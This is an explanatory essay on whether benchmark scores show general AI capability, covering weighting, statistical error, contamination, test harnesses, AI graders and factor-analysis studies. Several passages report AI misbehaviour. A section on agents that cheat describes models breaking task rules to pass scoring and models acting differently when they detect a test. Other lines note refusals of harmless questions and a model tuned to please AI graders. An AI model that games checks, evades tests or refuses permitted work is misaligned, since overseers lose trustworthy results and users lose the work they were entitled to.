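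Low scores were also hard to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test setup. Anyone who took the original score as a measure of general intelligence would have badly underestimated the model.

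Chollet's definition has a great advantage for claims about general progress, because it applies to tasks that nobody has thought of yet. But it doesn't cover everything people mean by intelligence, as *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues, though the paper accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Efficient learning can also matter very little to someone who just wants a job done, such as a user whose model fills in tax forms correctly after learning from a billion examples.

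### Covering paid work

For people who care mainly about jobs, a general AI is one that can do a large share of the work in an economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, sets out to test this. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, favouring knowledge work with a large total wage bill. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

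GDPval uses public statistics to choose occupations, so others can check the choice or repeat it for another country. This is much better than asking colleagues for suggestions, which is how GLUE began. GDP helps decide which occupations are included, but each one then has the same number of tasks, whatever its size. Despite the benchmark's name, a simple average of the results therefore doesn't show what share of GDP a model could produce. The design also largely leaves out manual work.

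Most other benchmarks cover far less of the economy. *AI Agents for Human Work*, a project that matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents with occupations, found that they concentrate on programming, although 92.4% of employment is in other fields. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, reports that GDPval touched 47.8% of the work activities in the project's classification and that all the benchmarks together touched 56.5%.

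A finer classification shows larger gaps in coverage. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses O*NET, a US government database that divides work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each benchmark item with the O*NET tasks it resembled. A task counted as covered if at least five items matched it. Only 924 tasks, or about 5%, were covered, and only 208 occupations had any covered tasks. The map includes 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in the group that includes doctors and nurses. Lawyers' tasks are well covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly appear. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

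Mercor has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells evaluation and training data to AI companies and could sell more to fill the gaps in the map. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced $750 million in new funding to expand that business. Mercor acknowledges that its method also understates coverage, because it left out benchmarks that leading models had already saturated and limited the number in each job family. On the other hand, an occupation appears on the map if just one of its tasks has five matching items, and the average occupation has about 20 tasks. The exact percentages deserve little trust, but the unevenness is too large for these choices to explain easily, and *AI Agents for Human Work* found a similar concentration.

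*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues against trying to cover the whole economy. This benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis has 206 very hard tasks in 11 domains, such as chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and Patel expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models earn back their high cost. They therefore deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance, and call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET.

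This makes sense for an investor who wants to know which model will earn the most at the top of the market. If a cheap model already handles most insurance paperwork, testing the newest models on it would reveal little about how they differ. But the makers also want GDPx to be the best benchmark of "general agentic capabilities", and their way of choosing tasks doesn't support that, because they picked the domains where they expect AI to matter most. Even if their revenue forecast is correct, a model that improved only in those domains would look more general on GDPx without becoming any better at the rest of the economy's work.

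### How weights decide a ranking

Even people who agree on the domains can disagree about which model is better. Suppose that models A and B take tests in three domains:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Equal weights | Half the weight on domain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 72 | 71.3 | 71 |

With equal weights, B leads by 71.3 to 70. If someone considers domain 1 more important and gives it half the weight, with a quarter for each of the others, A leads by 75 to 71 on the same answers.

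A small change in the weights is enough to reverse the ranking here. If w is the weight on domain 1 and the other two domains share the rest equally, A scores 60 + 30w and B scores 72 − 2w. A is ahead whenever w is greater than 0.375, and equal weighting sets w at 0.333. Equal weights are no more neutral than others, because they depend on how the domains are divided. Splitting domain 1 into two domains with the same scores would raise its share from a third to a half and put A ahead.

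Leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero. Some models refuse certain GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) for safety reasons. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) therefore published a second leaderboard in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that leaves out those domains and gives partial credit for incomplete answers. They think either version could be considered correct. A refusal matters to a customer who needs the work done, but it may not show whether the model could do it. OpenAI came first on both leaderboards.

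If one model does at least as well as another in every domain and better in some, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. GPT-5 outranks GPT-4 in this way on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, which makes the claim of general improvement much safer than the totals of 57% and 27% would on their own. On GDPx at its launch, no model led in every domain. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, hardware design and trading, Gemini 4 Carbon at biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra at materials science and at tasks related to improving AI itself. Calling any of them the most generally capable requires deciding how much each kind of work should count, and anyone who decides this after seeing the scores can choose which model ranks first.

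## Checking that a score reflects the ability and not the test conditions

Any ranking depends on accurate scores, however its makers weight the tasks. But a model's score can be due to luck, answers it saw in training, the software around it or a lenient grader.

### Luck in the choice of questions

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the typical size of this chance variation, known as the standard error, is

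√(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA Diamond, the most demanding part of GPQA, has 198 questions. For a model that scores 90% on it, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or 2.1 percentage points. Suppose a rival scores 93%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 1.8²), or 2.8 points, so the three-point lead is about one standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and a three-point lead at these scores would reach that threshold with about 660 questions.

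An easier remedy is to compare the models question by question. In this example, one model got 178 questions right and the other 184. If the second model got everything right that the first did, plus six more, all six disagreements went the same way. That is like getting the same side on six coin tosses, which happens about 3% of the time. But if the models disagreed on 30 questions, with the second right on 18 and the first right on 12, the result could easily be chance. The total scores are the same in both cases, so the tester needs the individual answers to tell them apart.

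Comparing models on the same questions usually helps, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually easy or difficult set affects both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In Miller's example of two fictional models, Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three benchmarks, by slightly wider margins than it loses the third. But both of Dreadnought's wins are within the range of chance, while Galleon's win, on a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions, is not. Counting how many benchmarks a model leads, as company announcements encourage readers to do, can therefore favor the wrong model.

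Language models add a second source of chance, because they may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources across many benchmarks and found that, when two models are compared question by question, the variation in their answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. Testers can reduce the effect of this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the results. For models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, comparing two single-run averages can detect only gaps of 11 points or more. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

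Miller advises against lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, which some testers do to get steadier answers. At a lower temperature, a model that used to get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers no longer vary, but its score depends more heavily on which questions are in the test.

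Standard errors are also too small when testers treat related questions as independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so the real ones are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

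Even a correctly calculated error bar accounts only for chance variation in the score. The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, but few benchmark creators choose them that way. The error bar also doesn't account for questions the model had already seen or for mistakes in the answer key.

### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Contamination often happens by accident. Developers train models on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. If a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's problems on its own but has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score about 76%, because it also gets right the 30% of memorized problems that it would otherwise have missed.

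Developers can search their training data for the text of the questions. Outsiders rarely have access to that data, but they can give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it completes it word for word, or test it on newly written questions of the same kind, as researchers did with GSM8K. Neither test is conclusive, because a model that cannot recite a question may still have learned the answer from a paraphrase, and a lower score on new questions may only mean that they are harder.

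A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability. The model has to fix 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, and automated tests check each fix. The original fixes are public. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark after finding that leading models from several developers could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem description, for some tasks.

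OpenAI also reviewed 138 of the problems, chosen because its model often failed them, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Some tests rejected working repairs, for instance because they required a detail that the description never mentioned. If no repair written without seeing the original could pass these roughly 82 faulty problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the full set of 500. The true limit is probably higher, because some good repairs will match the tests' requirements by chance. But a score well above the limit is suspicious, since the easiest way to meet an unstated requirement is to have seen the original repair.

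Faulty answer keys distort scores most near the top of the scale. When 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that scores 94% may be nearly perfect, and another that scores 96% may have scored higher by making the same mistakes as the key. Even careful creators write many bad questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues' own audit removed 115 of 251 groups of questions that people could solve easily, because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

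Experts can fix faulty answer keys by checking the questions, including some that the models got right. Reviewers who look only at failures will find correct answers marked wrong but never wrong answers marked correct, so their corrections can only raise scores. To address leaks, evaluators can write new questions and keep some of them secret.

### The software around the model

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games show how much the test setup can affect a score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

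The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard one gives every developer's model the same simple interface. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down and loses the private reasoning behind the move. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July 2026, it found that the model had to work out the game again on every turn, and that the software dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

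ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapted setup while using less computation. On the games that the model solved with both setups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The reasoning effort setting also made almost no difference with the adapted setup, where the model's score never fell below 96.7%. With the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting. The standard setup evidently measured, in large part, how well the model worked after losing its earlier reasoning.

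OpenAI argues that testers should use the adapted settings because its models learn with them and customers use them. ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats all developers alike, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage without special arrangements. These positions are compatible because the two scores support different claims. The 70.3% supports a claim about how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with other models given the same minimal interface. The 100% supports a claim about what the model can do with the memory features its developer built, which is closer to what most people mean by its capability. The 100% would support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at these games than a rival only if the rival had an equally well-adapted setup.

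Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other can overstate progress. ARC Prize's results table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, which came out two months later, and does not show beside the figures which setup produced them. The older score comes from the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on the same setup was therefore from about 8% to 63%, which is still enormous, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from the software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly criticizes OpenAI for using the 99.9% to announce the arrival of AGI (a "harness" is the software around a model). The headline goes too far, though, because the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same software.

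The percentages measure efficiency, not the share of games won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 70.3% does not mean that it plays worse than most people.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, which let the model write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. The results show a lot about what the model can do with a computer, but the human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

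Benchmarks for customer-service agents often use a language model to play the customer, so the test conditions include a second AI. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which replacing that model with a different one changed the agents' success rate by up to nine points. Compared with real people, the simulated customers also made hard tasks look harder and moderately difficult tasks look easier.

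No test setup is neutral, so testers need to describe the one they used and, where possible, report scores from more than one. ARC Prize now publishes scores from two kinds of setup.

### Ceiling and floor

A model that can do something doesn't necessarily do it every time. Kelly and colleagues define a model's ceiling as what it gets right at least once in several tries, and its floor as what it gets right every time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five out of six tries. Its expected score on a single try is 83%. If a tester picks four of the six tries at random, at least one must be right, so the ceiling is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer, so the floor is 33%.

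*Humanity's First Exam* groups its 544 questions into sets of four close variants. The five best models score 96% to 98% on a single try, but average 86% on a stricter measure that requires sixteen right answers per set.

The drop is partly arithmetic. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would give sixteen right answers in a row only 85% of the time. The strict score also magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Neither gap is more correct, but each on its own gives a very different impression of how far apart the models are.

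These failures look more like occasional slips than a general inability to do a given kind of task. In most of the question groups where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it had trouble with only one question and got the other three right on all six tries. More reasoning prevents some slips but not others. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort level from low to high added 42.4 points to its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only 3.1 points on visual ones. Across all the models, misperceived images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

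The researchers deliberately chose questions on which at least one model had made a mistake, so the 86% doesn't measure how reliable the models are in everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people tried one question from each group and answered 90.8% correctly, even though the researchers had already discarded questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than that on a single try. The four people didn't try the variants or repeat the test, so there is no human floor to compare with the models'.

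The use of a model's answers determines whether the ceiling or the floor is better evidence. The ceiling matters more to a mathematician whose computer can check proofs, because she can discard failed attempts and needs the model to succeed only once. A company that lets a model pay invoices without supervision depends on the floor. One may have improved much more than the other, so anyone who claims that models have become more capable should specify which they mean.

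### Errors by AI graders

Testers need only an answer key to grade multiple-choice questions, but to grade essays, reports and conversations they often use another language model, which is cheap but makes mistakes.

A grader that is too lenient makes models look more alike. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. Models that get 50% and 80% right will then score 60% and 84%, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 24. Testers who know the grader's error rate can correct for this, here by subtracting 0.2 from the score and dividing by 0.8. To find the error rate, they need people to mark a sample of the same answers. They should do this for each model, because a grader may accept wrong answers more often when they are written in one model's style than in another's. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may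 not be what the user wanted.

The percentage of cases in which a grader agrees with people can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are correct, a grader that approves everything will agree with a careful human 90% of the time, even though it is useless. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement and would give that grader a zero. Caban looked at 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26, including some on well-known benchmarks, reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems rather than at random, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

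For *Humanity's First Exam*, a competitor's model reviewed the answers marked wrong. This check is better than most and suggests that the grader rarely rejected good answers, but it does not show how often the grader accepted bad ones. Such errors are less likely in this benchmark than they would be for essays because its answers are short and definite.

Testers must also decide how to score a question that a model doesn't answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on *Humanity's First Exam*, although the questions are harmless. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which lowers the model's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. This scoring is reasonable for measuring how useful the model is, but less reasonable for measuring whether it has a particular ability, such as counting mugs.

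Automatic scoring rules can fail as badly as AI graders. Caban cites an audit that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for agents. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks about airline bookings. This can happen when the right response to a customer's request is to refuse it, and the scoring program checks only that the booking hasn't changed. Running an agent that does nothing is therefore a useful way to check a benchmark. If that agent scores 38%, another agent's score of 50% is much less impressive than it seems.

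### Agents that cheat

When an agent that does nothing passes a task, it does so by accident, but more capable agents sometimes find ways to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Suppose one agent honestly completes 40% of its tasks and passes half of the rest by cheating. It will score 70% and appear better than an honest agent that completes 60%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The Decoder reports that every leading model in the institute's study of hacking tests tried to cheat, although none was prompted to. In some cases, the model's reasoning noted that an action was against the rules, and the model took it anyway. AISI used a language model to search the records of the agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. Because this monitor may miss cases,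 AISI treats its rates as minimums.

The main remedies are reading those records and keeping the scoring program out of the agent's reach. How to count a run in which the agent cheated depends on the claim. For a customer, the run is a failure because the work did not get done. As evidence of capability, it is closer to a missing result, since the agent might have been able to do the task honestly, so it is sensible to close the loophole and run the test again. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. If they behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, even accurate scores will be misleading, particularly on honesty and safety.

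## Testing whether different benchmarks measure one ability

A model may come first on a dozen benchmarks, with accurate scores on all of them. Whether this is evidence of a general ability depends partly on how scores on those benchmarks correlate across models. If models that do well in law also tend to do well in physics and programming, a common factor may underlie the scores. If they don't, the average only summarises a dozen separate skills.

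### Correlations and factors

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then calculate the correlation, a number from −1 to 1, between each pair of columns. It is positive if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, and close to zero if the two sets of scores are unrelated. The difficulty of the benchmarks doesn't matter. If three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a hard benchmark and 70, 75 and 80 on an easy one, the correlation is 1.

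In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, and helped invent factor analysis to study it.

Factor analysis tries to reproduce all the correlations in a table from a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors. With one factor, the model is

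score on benchmark j = λ_j × G + e_j

The scores are standardised, so each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. G is an AI model's position on the general factor. The loading λ_j is how strongly benchmark j depends on that factor, and e_j is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations well enough, researchers add more factors.

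Principal component analysis is a simpler relative that doesn't separate out the specific parts. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, and the result is the first principal component. For k benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with one another, the component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across twelve benchmarks whose average correlation was 0.79. That share is largely the average correlation in another form, so it adds little information about how models work. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, the first component would account for 81% of the variance. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. Even if they were completely unrelated, the first component would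 account for 25% of the variance with four benchmarks and 8% with twelve.

### How strong the pattern is

An early large study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. All the correlations among twelve tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Human intelligence tests usually have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

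Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory under the general factor: reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, and reading and writing. That model didn't produce a usable solution, so they ended up with the general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading.

The twelve tests had limited variety. All of them used text, and the three knowledge tests were practically the same test, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. Many also had hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of luck on scores and so raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (expertise the models have acquired).

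Zhu studied much newer models, using a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but the main findings rest on the 96 that had results on all twelve benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks cover areas such as science, physics research and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, include GDPval and tests in which a model must use tools to serve customers or operate a computer.

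To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu generated random tables of the same size and kept only factors larger than random data would usually produce. The first factor's size was 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The economic benchmarks also correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with one another.

In these tests, skills in different fields clearly do not vary independently. This removes one reason to doubt the claim about Claude Fable 5.2. But correlations this strong could have several causes, and some have little to do with a single ability.

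### Model size

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and that alone would produce positive correlations between benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this explanation using 4,395 open models and 19 types of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes formal logic, counting objects and detecting sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, which excludes variation specific to each task. A model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training, accounted for about 47% of the variation in this factor.

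Kearns then predicted every task score from model size and correlated the parts that size did not predict. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale.

The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. An average correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the correlations that led psychologists to propose a general factor in people, and model size explains less than half of the variation in the factor across models. Some of the remaining variation could still reflect scale, because scale also includes the amount of training data, which parameter count doesn't measure.

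Kearns also reports that the dominant factor disappears in a better statistical model, where the two largest factors take 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Unlike the original, this model includes the size of the AI models and rescales the scores to allow for slower improvement near the top and bottom of each test. But rescaling alone gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to explain why the dominant factor disappears, and adding size made little difference.

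Even the number of factors depends on the study. Kearns compared the data with random tables, as Zhu did, but kept five factors where Zhu kept one. Kearns's much larger sample may be part of the reason. Random correlations are smaller among thousands of models, so weaker factors can pass the test.

A perfect correlation between the factor and model size wouldn't show what the factor is either. A car with a bigger engine may be better at towing, climbing and overtaking, all because it is more powerful. Model size could similarly raise one ability that many tasks use, or it could improve many separate skills in different ways. The correlations would look the same in both cases.

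### Release date

Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead. In an analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of that factor's variation (R² = 0.505). Removing the time trend from every benchmark reduced the first factor's share to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are compatible with no effect.

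*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a similar fall with five benchmarks and 19 models. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance in the original scores and 77% after Krakauer removed the time trend. The benchmarks' detrended scores were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. Models that scored better than expected for their release date on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others.

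Dates matter because separate traits that increase over the same period will be correlated. Between the ages of five and fifteen, for example, children grow taller, run faster and learn more words. A table of these measurements for children of all ages would have a strong first factor, although no single ability makes a child both tall and articulate. Zhu acknowledges that the benchmark correlations are consistent with both one underlying capability and "several capabilities that improve together over time".

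Removing the time trend isn't always the right correction, however. Later models have better data and training methods, so part of the trend is real improvement. The claim that AI has improved across many fields since 2024 is about that trend, and scores that rise together in all those fields are evidence for it. The adjusted figures are useful to a customer choosing between two current models, who needs to know whether the one that is better at mathematics will probably be better at drafting contracts too.

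### The choice of models

The strength of a general factor also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general level and a part specific to the benchmark, and the specific parts have a variance of 1. In a sample covering several years, general levels might have a variance of 9. Any two benchmarks would then have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models from a single month, the variance in general level might be only 1, which would lower the correlation to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. With twelve benchmarks, the first component would explain 91% of the variance in the first sample and 54% in the second, even though the models work in the same way.

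The figure can vary substantially with the models included. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 93% of the variance among all 22 models with complete scores. When models were grouped by release date, it explained 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven from the following months, and 64% for four released from September 2024 onwards, after the first reasoning models appeared. Krakauer interprets this decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

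Four models are far too few to establish that models have become more specialised, as Krakauer concedes. Saturation could also explain the fall in correlations. The best models had close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, and when every model scores around 90%, many of the remaining differences come from luck and faulty answer keys. This would lower the correlations even if the models were no more specialised than before.

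The result also depends on how models are counted. Zhu's main analysis treats a model's different reasoning settings as separate rows. With one row for each underlying model, the first factor's share rises from 74.5% to 90.2%. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so someone arguing for or against a general factor could pick the figure that suits their case.

Many models also resemble one another because their developers use overlapping collections of web text or build on the same open model, so a sample of 591 models provides far fewer than 591 independent pieces of evidence. Differences in how developers use this text could also make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Some developers may use more of it or clean it better, and since it covers law, physics and programming, their models would improve in all three. Training data that every model shares can't produce this correlation, because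 it doesn't explain why some models score higher than others.

Before psychologists compare groups of people on a test, they check whether the test measures the same thing in each group. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) lists frameworks for such checks among the strengths psychology could bring to AI evaluation. Without such a check, a factor found among small open models from 2024 is weak evidence about how the leading models of late 2026 differ from one another.

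### Whether the names of benchmarks mean anything

Psychologists use convergent and discriminant evidence to check whether a test measures the concept it is named for. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same concept, such as two reasoning tests. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different concepts, such as a reasoning test and a knowledge test. If every test agrees equally well with every other, the scores don't support labeling some of them "reasoning" tests.

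Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both patterns by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities and 39 on safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and left out eight that were saturated or had problems with answer formats.

The benchmarks did not clearly separate reasoning from knowledge. Model rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as well with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with those on another reasoning benchmark. The researchers then tried to predict individual held-back answers, once assuming that two benchmarks measured the same ability and once assuming that each measured a separate ability.

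If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, estimating separate abilities for the two benchmarks in a pair should improve predictions most when one tests reasoning and the other tests knowledge. The improvement was only 0.011 for such pairs, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method can detect a difference when there is one, since the improvement was 0.062 for benchmarks of refusal (turning down harmful requests) and over-refusal (turning down harmless ones).

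This result supports the case for a general factor and weakens many narrower claims. A company that reports a higher score on a reasoning benchmark has little basis for saying reasoning in particular has improved. However, it doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Height and arm length are different measurements, even though tall people usually have long arms. To separate the two abilities, researchers would need models that are strong in one and weak in the other.

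Desai and colleagues also found that results on different benchmarks can correlate because the benchmarks are scored in the same way. They compared only reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which they divided into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key exactly, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format was a stronger predictor of high correlations than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer helped predict correlations. The choice of grader, including any errors it makes, thus seems to matter more here than whether answers are multiple choice or written.

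Format is unlikely to explain the whole general factor. Refusal is a safety concept, so this comparison may not apply to a set of capability benchmarks. Zhu's benchmarks correlate at 0.79 even though they use several formats, including multiple-choice questions, computer tasks that a program checks, and head-to-head comparisons of professional work.

*BenchMIRT*, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, examines the individual questions inside benchmarks. It uses results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. Its method, a form of item response theory, allows each question to depend on more than one ability. Ai2 gave the method no information about what the benchmarks were supposed to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning.

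Some benchmarks didn't match their labels. BBQ is meant to show whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one item, two people go to the gym and the model has to say which one is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Ai2 found that BBQ aligned much more closely with general reasoning than with safety, and Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from its correlations with other benchmarks.

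Other benchmarks mix different kinds of questions. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests, which mostly measure safety, and harmless ones, which Ai2 found to be more closely associated with general reasoning. A model could raise its average score by improving on either type, and the average alone wouldn't show which type had improved.

BenchMIRT is good evidence that one ability isn't enough to describe everything people test. But its two dimensions partly reflect Ai2's choice of benchmarks. Ten of the 16 benchmarks tested safety, so a safety dimension was likely to appear, and the analysis couldn't have found an ability that none of the benchmarks tested.

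### What a single index misses

A second factor may contain useful information even if it is too weak to pass a statistical test. Zhu tested this by hiding the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicting them from the other eleven. One prediction used the average of the eleven scores as a single index, and another used three factors, which allowed different kinds of benchmark to have different weights.

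The single index predicted the hidden scores well, accounting for 77% of their variation, while the three factors accounted for 81%. Using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. This gain is small but probably real for ridge regression, the linear method that predicted best. With the same method, the average gain was slightly larger when Zhu hid the eight other benchmarks, so the information missing from the single index isn't specific to economic tasks.

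Methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups, gave the opposite result, with three factors increasing the average squared error by 0.18 or 0.23. The tree methods also predicted worse than ridge regression when they used only the single index, perhaps because 96 models are too few for them. This is a reason to trust the linear result more, but Zhu's plan didn't specify a method, so the advantage of several factors remains tentative.

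The predictors for the hidden benchmark always included other economic benchmarks. Zhu didn't hide all four at once, which would have been a harder test of whether academic results are enough to predict results on work-like tasks.

### From a general factor to a general ability

A general factor is a statistical result about a table of scores. The claim that a general ability causes the scores goes further, and psychologists have argued about it for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes between *g* as a summary of correlations, which most researchers accept, and *g* as something in the mind that produces them, which many do not.

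In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that test scores could be correlated without a general ability, because different tests use some of the same skills. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test uses 80 of them, chosen at random, two tests will share 64 skills on average. Their correlation will be about 64/80, or 0.8, which is almost exactly what Zhu found. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities without a common source become correlated over time because they help one another develop, as learning to read helps a child learn history.

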